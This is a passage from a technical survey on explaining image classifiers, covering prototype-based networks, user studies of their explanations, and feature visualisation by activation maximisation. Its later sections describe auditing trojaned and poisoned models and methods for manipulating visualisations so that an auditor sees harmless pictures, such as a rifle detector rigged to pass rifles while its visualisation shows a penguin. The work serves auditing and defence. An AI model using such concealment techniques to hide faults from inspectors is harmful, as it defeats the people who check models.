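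3. Adjust the weights in the final sum. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, and this stage pushes the negative weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on arguments of the form "it is this species because it is not that one".

Projection changes the prototypes, so it could change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection doesn't change correct and confident predictions if the prototypes move only a little.

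A prototype is shown by enlarging its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the training photograph and cropping the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The matching part of the new image is marked in a similar way. The explanation consists of pairs of patches, each with its similarity and weight.

The design reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks tested. Adding together the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but anyone checking the combined model has three times as many prototypes to look through.

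### ProtoTree and PIP-Net

Later designs reduce the number of prototypes by sharing them between classes. ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. It calculates similarity as *e* to the power of −*d*², which is 1 for an exact match, 0.90 for *d*² = 0.1 and 0.37 for *d*² = 1 (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*). At each branching point, a high similarity means that the prototype is present in the image and a low one means that it is absent. The result determines which prototype to look for next, until the path ends at a class. An explanation can therefore rely on the absence of a feature, whereas ProtoPNet's last training stage discourages this.

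*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes how PIP-Net treats each channel of the last feature map as a prototype instead of using distances. In each cell of the map, softmax turns the channel values into shares that add up to 1, which pushes the cell towards a single prototype. PIP-Net then adds up each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image, using weights that are never negative, so a prototype can support a class but can't count against it. To illustrate a prototype, PIP-Net shows the ten training patches that activate it most. Researchers illustrate ordinary units the same way, but in PIP-Net the class score is a simple weighted sum of the activations.

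### Whether the displayed patch is the right one

In all three designs, the stored prototypes determine the answer. But each prototype is a list of numbers, and the patch only illustrates it. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree take the patch from the part of the photograph that corresponds to the cell's position in the grid. This treats the cell as if it depended only on the pixels beneath it, but in a deep network its values may depend on the entire image.

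Xu-Darme and colleagues tested the displayed regions by masking the pixels that the display ranked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and measuring how much of the original similarity remained. If the display is accurate, the similarity should fall sharply. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, an average of 98% remained, so the displayed pixels had almost no effect on the match. ProtoPNet did much better, with an average of 39% remaining on birds and 46% on cars.

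Their remedy is to trace the similarity score back through the network to the pixels, which they tried in two ways. Smoothgrads measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the score, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the deletion test for ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the similarity fell to 91% of its original value with Smoothgrads and 77% with PRP. Even PRP's figure is high because these prototypes depend on more than 2% of the image. The similarity fell below a fifth of its original value only after about 7% of the image was deleted, so a very small crop leaves out part of what the model used.

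The choice of display can change a user's opinion of the model. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its most important pixels lay on the bird. By this measure, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes showed background with the original display, 8.7% with Smoothgrads and 0.5% with PRP. For the matching regions in new images, the figures were 51.9%, 14.5% and 0.5%. Someone using the original display would conclude that ProtoTree often relies on branches and sky. This comparison alone wouldn't prove that PRP is more accurate, since a method that always highlighted the bird would also do well, but the deletion test supports the same conclusion. A display can also hide a real bias. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work in which ProtoPNet's display hid a strong association between a class and an irrelevant artefact.

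Several other successors of ProtoPNet share its code, including the original display, and probably have the same fault.

### The semantic gap

Even a correctly located pair of patches may mislead, because patches that are close in the network's representation may look different to a person, and patches that look the same may be far apart in it. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) called this mismatch a "semantic gap" and produced both failures in ProtoPNet.

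In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues started with a photograph of a correctly classified bird whose head matched a stored prototype of a head. They added noise to the photograph to make the prototype less similar to the bird's head and more similar to another part of its body. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. The model still named the right species, but it now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, and more strongly than it had matched the real head. They tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They moved at least one prototype's match in 99.5% of the photographs with one network and in 93% with a larger one.

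Such noise is unlikely to arise by accident, so their other experiment matters more in practice. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEGs and left the other 100 species alone. Similar differences in compression could arise when a dataset combines images from several sources, such as different hospitals. The resulting models were 80–82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45–50% on the originals. They had evidently learned to use traces of compression to identify species, yet their explanations still consisted of plausible pairs of bird parts. A patch displays all its properties together, so viewers can't tell from it that compression was the one that mattered. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tackles this problem by adding information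 about why two patches match.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried a remedy for each failure. To counter the noise, they used adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training images so that the model learns to withstand it. This cut the success rate of their manipulation from 99.5% to 34% for the smaller network and from 93% to 27% for the larger one. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 56% and from 80% to 59%, a loss that few users would accept. To counter the compression problem, they compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76–78%, close to that of normally trained models, and the similarities became much steadier, though not completely steady. This remedy is easy to apply, but it only works for an artefact that someone has thought of in advance.

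### HIVE's tests with people

The deletion and noise experiments test the model and do not measure whether its explanations help people. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) examined this in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. It compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that produce heatmaps. GradCAM marks the regions of an image that contributed to an ordinary classifier's prediction, and BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions. All four methods explained bird classifications, and the studies hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

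In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy in the agreement task and 25% in the distinction task. Kim and colleagues simplified the prototype explanations after trying them on a few people. For ProtoPNet, they left out most of the technical detail and focused on the matched patches. The full ProtoTree, with 511 branching points and up to ten steps per prediction, had overwhelmed people, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

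| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct prediction picked out of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an explanation makes a prediction seem right whether or not it is. Participants accepted the smallest share of wrong predictions with ProtoPNet.

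The last row covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. All four methods scored above chance, and a heatmap method scored higher than both prototype methods. When the model was wrong, GradCAM's score fell to 26.4%, about chance. Kim and colleagues report no such test for the prototype methods, so it is unclear whether stored patches help people find the right answer when the model is wrong.

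ProtoTree probably scored low because people and models disagree about what looks similar. Confusion about decision trees was not the cause, since participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly. Their ratings of ProtoTree's matches had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's own scores, and there was no statistically significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. The semantic gap therefore appears on ordinary photographs, without added noise or compression.

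Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if its accuracy was at least 6.2% higher in low-risk uses and 10.9% higher in high-risk ones. This preference is a poor guide to whether the explanations helped, because participants had often accepted wrong predictions.

### A larger comparison of prototype methods

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise several aspects of HIVE. HIVE covered only two prototype methods and tested them on one dataset. It used finely graded ratings, which different people may use differently. It marked patches with rectangles, which can cover much more than the region of high similarity. It also grouped prototypes by class and hid their activation values, whereas the model combines all the prototypes. The last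 objection is the most serious, because people can't follow the model's weighted sum without the activation values.

Their own study used photographs of birds, cars, and several groups of cats and dogs and their wild relatives. They tested six prototype classifiers and ACE, the method that clusters image segments by their activations. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the classifiers were:

- TesNet, which forces the prototypes of a class to differ from one another;
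- ProtoPool, in which classes draw on a common pool of prototypes;
- Deformable ProtoPNet, in which the parts of a prototype can shift position;
- SPARROW, which tries to give each prototype a narrow and unique meaning.

Davoodi and colleagues outlined the region of high activation instead of drawing a rectangle around it, and required participants to pass a qualifying test. In separate experiments, participants judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the subject, and whether the prototype and the matching region of a new image showed the same thing. In another experiment, they saw the ten most activated prototypes for an image, each with its relative activation and a number representing its class, and guessed the model's answer.

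| Method | Prototype marks a relevant part | Prototype and region show the same thing | Participants guess the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| ACE | 53% | 31% | – |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

Even with the best method, people saw the same thing in fewer than half of the pairs, which is a serious problem for explanations that consist of such pairs. Davoodi and colleagues explain that, for the classifier to work, an image only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it isn't close in absolute terms. They found that TesNet could tell seven groups of animals apart with 88% accuracy using a single prototype for each, although these prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. Some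 of the mismatches may also come from the display, because an outline is tighter than a rectangle but can still be in the wrong place if it follows the same enlarged map.

The high scores for guessing the model's answer show that the voting is easy to follow, but not that the patches are informative. Davoodi and colleagues kept only images for which the ten displayed prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Participants could also see each prototype's class, so they could add up the activations for each class without looking at the photographs. This also explains the contrast with HIVE, where participants had neither class numbers nor activations and picked the correct bird from ProtoPNet's explanations only 54.5% of the time.

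ProtoPool failed even this easier test. Each of its prototypes belongs to several classes, and its decisions depend on many of them. On the bird photographs, the ten most activated prototypes reproduced only 12% of its decisions, and the top 100 of 202 reproduced 39%.

### Splitting and generating prototypes

A single prototype may also cover two different things. Michalski and colleagues give examples from PIP-Net, including a prototype that mixed throats and heads of different colours. Their system, YoursProtoP, lets a user split such a prototype by sorting some of its patches into two groups. The program copies the prototype, then trains the original to respond to one group and the copy to the other, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Finally, it retrains the weights that connect the two prototypes to the classes.

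A network may have hundreds of prototypes, so YoursProtoP also suggests which ones to split. It looks for prototypes whose patches form separate groups, each with at least two patches that the network represents similarly. This saves work, but because it relies on the network's measure of similarity, it would miss a prototype that mixes two things the network barely distinguishes.

Michalski and colleagues tested the system on artificial birds with known parts, then ran separate user studies with photographs of birds, cars and pets. Participants checked whether a prototype was inconsistent, chose how to split it and judged the new prototypes. The researchers conclude that splitting makes prototypes more consistent without reducing the model's accuracy. This evidence is weaker than a prediction test, because people may judge the results of a split more favorably when they chose it themselves.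 The approach is unusual in changing the model to fit people's concepts, since most methods look for a description of the model as it is.

In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) make prototypes for existing classifiers without any photographs, for cases in which privacy rules put the original data out of reach. They replace the channels of the last feature map with weighted sums of those channels, and reverse the change in the final layer so that the model's answers stay the same. They choose the sums to make each new channel as "pure" as possible. A channel's purity in a cell of the feature map is its activation divided by the length of the vector of all activations in that cell. If a cell has activations (3, 4), the length is 5 and the second channel's purity is 0.8. Rotating the axes can turn the vector into (0, 5), which raises the second channel's purity to 1. An image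 generator then produces pictures in which the chosen channel is pure, and these serve as prototypes.

In a user study, participants had to choose the explanation that fitted an ImageNet photograph. They were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, which both show crops of real photographs. ProDG's advantage is tentative because the study used only three ImageNet photographs and Borycki and colleagues do not report how many people took part. When participants ranked the methods by how well they explained the model's decision, the average ranks were close, at 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. Another concern is that ProDG's generator may be unable to draw features outside its training.

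### Parts that people can find again

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns prototypes of parts without class labels. It builds on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images alone, without changing it. For each image, DisParQ selects at most 16 of 1,024 prototypes and assigns every location to exactly one. It also stores a short code for how each part looks in that image, since two wheels may match the same prototype and still look different. A small transformer uses this description to reconstruct DINOv2's summary of the whole image, from which a simple classifier can predict the class.

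A classifier using this description was 83.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for one using DINOv2's own summary. But the link between part and class is less direct than in ProtoPNet, where anyone can see how much each match adds to the class score. Pardyl and colleagues estimate how much a part matters by removing it from the description and measuring how far the class score falls.

A user study compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, whose concepts come from a model trained on images and text. Each of 120 participants answered 42 questions. In half, they saw the patches that most strongly activated a prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same feature. In the other half, they saw such patches beside a new image with four marked regions and had to choose which region the model had matched to the prototype, or "none of the above". The table gives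 the share of correct choices. Guessing would give at most 25%. PartImageNet is a varied collection of animals, vehicles and other objects with labelled parts.

| Method | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 65% | 73% | 69% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| CFM | 52% | 50% | 57% | 49% |

Participants also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent overall, but on individual datasets the ratings didn't always match how often people found the right region. On birds, people rated DisParQ's prototypes as clearly more consistent than PIP-Net's, yet found the right region about equally often with both. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings, yet DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net in helping them find the region was larger than on any other dataset. Consistency ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people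 can use the prototypes.

The scores are encouraging compared with HIVE's, but the task was easier. Participants only had to find a part in a new image, not judge whether the model's answer was right. Their answers were also scored against the model's own map. Each location in a vision transformer draws on information from the rest of the image, so a person can point to the same place as the model without knowing which pixels produced the match.

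## Synthesising images that activate a unit or class

Activation maximisation is the usual way to synthesise an image of what a unit responds to, and the resulting image is called a feature visualisation. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers look for the stimuli that make a cell fire most strongly (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, 2019). Erhan and colleagues introduced the method for artificial networks in 2009, according to *Feature Visualization*. Early versions produced images that were hard to recognise, so several papers, including *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), added constraints to make them clearer.

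### Following the gradient

The gradient gives how fast the activation changes as each number in the image increases. Training uses the same kind of calculation to change a network's weights, whereas activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

*SALVE* (2025), which applies the method to sparse-autoencoder features, uses a typical objective:

maximise *f*(*x*) − *λ*₁‖*x*‖² − *λ*₂TV(*x*).

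Here *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation on the image *x*. Subtracting ‖*x*‖², the sum of the squared pixel values, discourages extreme values. TV(*x*), the total variation, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 have the same sum of squares, but the first has a total variation of 3 and the second has 1. Subtracting TV(*x*) favours smooth areas over speckle. The researcher chooses *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, which control how much activation is traded for a tidier image.

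The procedure is:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the objective.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat from step 2, usually hundreds or thousands of times.

The target *f* can be one neuron, the average of a feature map, a direction or a class score. Olah and colleagues got better pictures of classes by maximising the score rather than the probability, possibly because the search can raise a probability just by making the other classes less likely.

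### Why the unpenalised image looks like noise

A simplified unit shows how the search can end in noise when the objective has no penalties. Suppose its activation is

*s* + 0.5 × (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₀₀),

where *s* is the amount of smooth yellow in the image and each *h* is the amount of a different fine pattern. Photographs contain plenty of yellow and almost none of the fine patterns, so on photographs the unit is a yellow detector. But gradient ascent raises each quantity in proportion to its weight. By the time *s* has risen by 1, each *h* has risen by 0.5, and the activation has risen by 26, of which the fine patterns contribute 25. If the patterns are independent and equally scaled, they also make up 96% of the change in the image, measured by squared pixel values. The yellow is there, but a viewer sees noise.

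Real networks are more complicated, and Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand what causes the noise. They attribute part of it to layers that shrink a feature map by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Networks trained to resist such changes produce less noise.

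### Penalties, transformations and Fourier parameterisation

The simplest remedy is to penalise fine patterns more heavily than broad ones. In the example above, subtracting *λs*² for the yellow and 100*λh*² for each fine pattern makes the best value of each *h* 200 times smaller than that of *s*. The fine patterns then make up about 0.25% of the image. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. But object edges also involve rapid changes between pixels, so these methods suppress real detail along with the noise. For example, the picture for a unit that responds to wire mesh could be misleadingly soft.

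Another remedy is to transform the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the transformation keep growing. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. If a checkerboard moves by one pixel, its light and dark squares swap places, so its effects on a position-sensitive unit tend to cancel over many random shifts, while a large yellow area hardly changes. This assumes that small shifts and rotations don't matter, which would be wrong for a unit that detects a precise angle.

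With Fourier parameterisation, the optimiser adjusts the waves that add up to an image instead of adjusting its pixels. These waves range from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and they are scaled so that the broad ones change more at each step. Olah and colleagues also separate colours that tend to vary together in photographs. The image with the highest activation stays the same, but the search may settle on a different one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards more natural images.

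These techniques worked well on the convolutional networks of the time. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the techniques fail on newer networks, however many transformations are added. The images they synthesised for a vision transformer's classes had far stronger high-frequency patterns than real photographs.

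### Phase-only optimisation

Their solution, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO sets the magnitudes to their averages over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases:

maximise the average of *f*(*τ*(*F*⁻¹(*re*^(*iφ*)))) over random transformations *τ*.

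In this formula, *r* holds the fixed magnitudes, *φ* holds the phases, and *F*⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The optimiser can't raise the activation by strengthening fine waves, so it has to arrange the existing waves into shapes. MACO needs no penalty, and its only transformations are adding noise and taking random crops. It also records which parts of the image had the largest gradients during the search and makes the rest transparent, so viewers don't study leftover noise.

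Fel and colleagues tested whether the pictures looked like the intended classes by running six other classifiers on them. For pictures made from a vision transformer, the classifiers recognised 48–84% of those made with MACO and 25–62% of those made with Fourier parameterisation. This is good evidence that MACO's pictures are more recognisable, but weaker evidence that they show what the transformer responds to.

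Their other results suggest a conflict between the two aims. Removing the transparency, the crops and the noise one after another raised the class score from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the pictures less like real photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural balance of waves to reveal a spurious feature. This might apply to classifiers that rely on traces of JPEG compression, like those Hoffmann and colleagues trained, because compression alters the fine waves that MACO holds fixed.

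### Generator networks and diffusion models

A generator network offers much stronger control. It turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the optimiser adjusts that list instead of the pixels, so it can only produce images that the generator can make. *Diffexplainer* (2024) points out that this restriction can hide a classifier's faults. For the "bee" class of CaffeNet, an older classifier, an earlier generator-based method kept producing images of bees, even though the classifier may have been relying on something else.

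*Diffexplainer* uses a diffusion model, a program that makes an image by removing noise in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Diffexplainer optimises the prompt as a list of numbers that people can't read. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, replaced this list with real words. A language model fills the blanks in a sentence, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the sentence, and the classifier's response guides the choice of better words. The language model stays fixed, and the optimiser adjusts only a separate list of numbers placed before the sentence, which influences the words the model picks. The gradient was too weak after passing back through the whole chain to this list, so DEXTER also adjusts the list to favour the words that have worked best so far. DEXTER needs no photographs and produces readable prompts as well as images.

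However, everything the classifier responds to must pass through a few words. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this an information bottleneck. A unit may respond to a texture that has no name, in which case no prompt will describe it well. Zhou and colleagues instead let the unit's activation guide each step of the diffusion model directly. They aim to draw images from the distribution

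*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*e*^(*βf*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *p*(*x*) is how common an image is among natural images, *β* is the strength of the guidance and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 90% of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give 2 and 1% give 4. With *β* = 1, about 43%, 32% and 26% of the sampled images come from these groups. With *β* = 2, the shares are 3%, 14% and 84%. Stronger guidance favours higher activations, but common images keep an advantage over freakish ones.

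Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, no distribution is closer to that of natural images than theirs. By their measure, it is at least as close as the distribution obtained by keeping every natural image above a cutoff. They also object that many images kept this way barely pass the cutoff, so a slightly different cutoff can change the selection and the unit's apparent meaning. But the proof assumes that *p* is the true distribution of natural images, which in practice a diffusion model only approximates. If that model rarely generates medical scans, for example, the images it produces for a unit that responds to scans may be misleading.

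### Showing several facets of one unit

Most of these methods search for one strongly activating image, although a unit may respond to several kinds. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, criticised earlier techniques for assuming that each neuron detects only one type of feature. They started the optimisation from varied photographs, hoping that each start would lead to a different facet. Olah and colleagues report that this had limited success and propose synthesising several images together, with a term that pushes them apart:

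maximise Σ *f*(*x*ₐ) − *μ* Σ cos(*G*ₐ, *G*ᵦ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different images and *μ* sets its strength. *G* is a table computed from a layer's feature maps. Its entry for channels *i* and *j* multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products, so it records which channels are active together but not where. The cosine is 1 if two images have the same table up to scale. Moving an object across the picture hardly changes the table, so the optimiser has to find different textures or objects to satisfy the term.

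In one case, a single visualisation showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that it detected fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Another neuron turned out to respond to several kinds of ball. For the unit whose top photographs all showed yellow cars, a diverse set might include a lemon if the unit responded to yellow in general.

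The diversity term can also mislead. Olah and colleagues found that pushing the images to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or separate the images in unnatural ways. A new object in a diverse set therefore still needs to be tested. A photograph of the object is better evidence than the synthetic image if the photograph also activates the unit.

### Transformers and current image encoders

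Carnemolla and colleagues observed in 2025 that activation maximisation had made limited progress in recent years, partly because its images were hard to interpret, and that the field had largely turned to heatmaps. But researchers have continued to adapt it to transformers. Zhu and Cangelosi's *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies one procedure to convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their intermediate layers. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise the neurons behind a prediction, as a step towards describing them in words.

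In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) synthesise an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of searching for a maximum. For each channel, they sort both sets of activations and match them by rank. If a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 2, 9 and 4 in the reference image, the targets become 9, 2 and 4. The highest activation stays at the same position, but its value moves towards the reference image's highest value. This discourages images that repeat one pattern everywhere, since a real photograph rarely produces so many high activations.

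Görgün and colleagues used five networks to synthesise pictures of ImageNet classes, then tested whether CLIP, which was not used to make them, could identify the class. The table gives the share it identified correctly, with real photographs for comparison. The last two networks are vision transformers.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
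| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

Even the networks being explained often misclassified the pictures. ViT-L-16 assigned only 25% of its Fourier pictures and 44% of its MACO pictures to the intended class, compared with 99.8% for VITAL. MACO had done much better in Fel and colleagues' own tests, which used other networks and larger images, so its performance may depend heavily on the settings.

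VITAL's pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but its reference images can introduce features that the model doesn't use to recognise the target. For a class, the reference images are random photographs that people have given that label. If a model recognised taxis only by their colour, taxi photographs would still produce activations for wheels and windows, and VITAL would optimise its picture to match them. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target. For a unit that detects beaks, this removes the grass that often appears behind birds.

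Zhou and colleagues tested their diffusion method on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, using units from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) returns to real photographs and shows the individual squares that most activate each feature, because features in early layers may respond to only one square of an image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends synthesis to features inside diffusion models themselves. It starts from an image that the model generated with the feature strengthened. This gives the optimiser a recognisable picture to refine, but also influences the final image.

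### How networks process synthetic images

A recognisable picture could still activate a unit for different reasons than photographs do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) first showed that this is possible by deliberately altering networks. The added components had almost no effect on how the networks processed natural images, but they determined the synthesised pictures. In one network, the pictures for the final layer could show the wrong classes or the Mona Lisa, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another, all 512 units of a layer had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

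Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar separation in an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. To test this, they ranked each layer's units by activation for each image and measured how similar the rankings were between pairs of images. They scaled the result so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs of different classes scored 0.

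Through the first two-thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class, meaning that a synthetic cat resembled a real cat no more than a real cat resembles an aeroplane or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a picture can have unusual colours and still show the right object. But the mismatch continued into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where it is harder to dismiss. The experiment covers only class pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method in one older network, so it doesn't show how MACO or VITAL would do.

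Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which inputs give a unit's lowest and highest responses guarantees little about its responses to other inputs. For example, two units might each respond to a single brightness value between 0 and 1. One stays close to 0 until brightness reaches 0.9 and then climbs to 1, while the other climbs almost to 1 by a brightness of 0.1 and then rises slowly. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so their visualisations are identical, yet at a brightness of 0.5 the first is nearly inactive and the second nearly fully active.

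The proof shows that, for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions, no way of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, so visualisations may still be informative about the networks that training usually produces, and most researchers look at other evidence too. But the proof rules out treating a visualisation as a complete account of an unknown unit.

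### Auditing abnormal models

If visualisations reflect how a model works, an abnormal model should have abnormal visualisations. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with 24 abnormal versions of the classifier ResNet-50. Some had been trained in unusual ways that changed their behaviour on most images. Others had narrower faults, such as a trojan or a missing class. They compared these with 12 normal models that differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training.

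Denain and Steinhardt tested five methods, four of which produce heatmaps. The fifth, Caricatures, synthesises an image *x*′ that exaggerates a layer's response to a photograph *x*, by maximising the dot product *f*(*x*′) · *f*(*x*) of the layer's activations for the two images. They made caricatures of 50 photographs using seven layers of each model. For each model, a program measured how much its caricatures differed from the normal models' caricatures, relative to how much the normal models' caricatures differed from one another. An abnormal model counted as detected if it scored higher than every normal one.

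| Abnormality | Models detected with Caricatures |
|---|---|
| Training on images with added random noise | 3 of 3 |
| Training to resist adversarial noise | 6 of 6 |
| Training on images with altered textures | 1 of 1 |
| Trojan | 6 of 6 |
| Reliance on a class number printed in the image | 1 of 4 |
| Training on images with blurred faces | 0 of 1 |
| One class missing from the training data | 0 of 3 |

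The heatmap methods also missed the last two abnormalities. A missing class may leave little to see, because a network can learn most of a dog breed's features from other dogs. Missing the printed numbers is more worrying, because those models had learned an obvious shortcut.

Detecting that a model is abnormal is also easier than finding the images on which it misbehaves. Denain and Steinhardt mixed normal and abnormal images and calculated how often an abnormal image scored higher than a normal one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For trojans, the heatmap methods achieved 94–100%. Caricatures achieved 69–93% in the last layer tested and generally did worse in earlier layers. For missing classes, they never exceeded 67%.

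Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so a failure is more informative than a success. An auditor would rarely have a dozen otherwise identical normal models, and half of the trojans came from poisoning 30–50% of the training data, far more than an attacker would need. A program compared the pictures, so the successes don't show that a person would have noticed anything.

### Deliberate manipulation

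Someone who wants to conceal a fault in a model can change the model so that its visualisations look harmless. Geirhos and colleagues did this by adding components, which an inspector could find by examining the network's structure. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) does it through further training alone, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Such attacks are possible because synthesis begins with images unlike any photograph, and a model's responses to those images can change without affecting its normal work.

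In one example, Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on CLIP that classified every assault rifle as harmless. Before the manipulation, the visualisation of the relevant feature clearly showed a rifle, which could have alerted an auditor. Afterwards it showed a penguin, although the feature still distinguished rifles from other images perfectly and the detector still recognised 98% of other weapons.

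As a defence, they propose looking at the photographs that activate the feature most. The top 100 for the rifle feature stayed largely the same after the manipulation and contained no penguins. This works because the attack is designed to preserve the model's responses to photographs. It isn't a complete safeguard, because an attacker can also manipulate which photographs activate a feature most, as *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed.

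### Checks for practitioners

Every visualisation is worth comparing with top-activating photographs, even without an attacker. If they differ, the visualisation may show a pattern that never occurs in real images, or the probe dataset may lack whatever the unit responds to. New photographs of the synthesised pattern can help decide between these explanations.

Another useful check is to repeat the synthesis from different random starts and look at all the results. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) did this for a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the images looked face-like across runs, but the image with the clearest face did not produce the highest activation, so keeping only the top result would have discarded it.

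Changing the constraints also helps. A detail that appears whether the constraint is MACO, a simple smoothness penalty or a diffusion model is more likely to come from the unit than one that appears only with the diffusion model. Practitioners can also measure how strongly each picture activates the unit, since one that barely activates it explains little, however beautiful it is. For class pictures, they can run Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison, although passing it doesn't prove that a picture is faithful.

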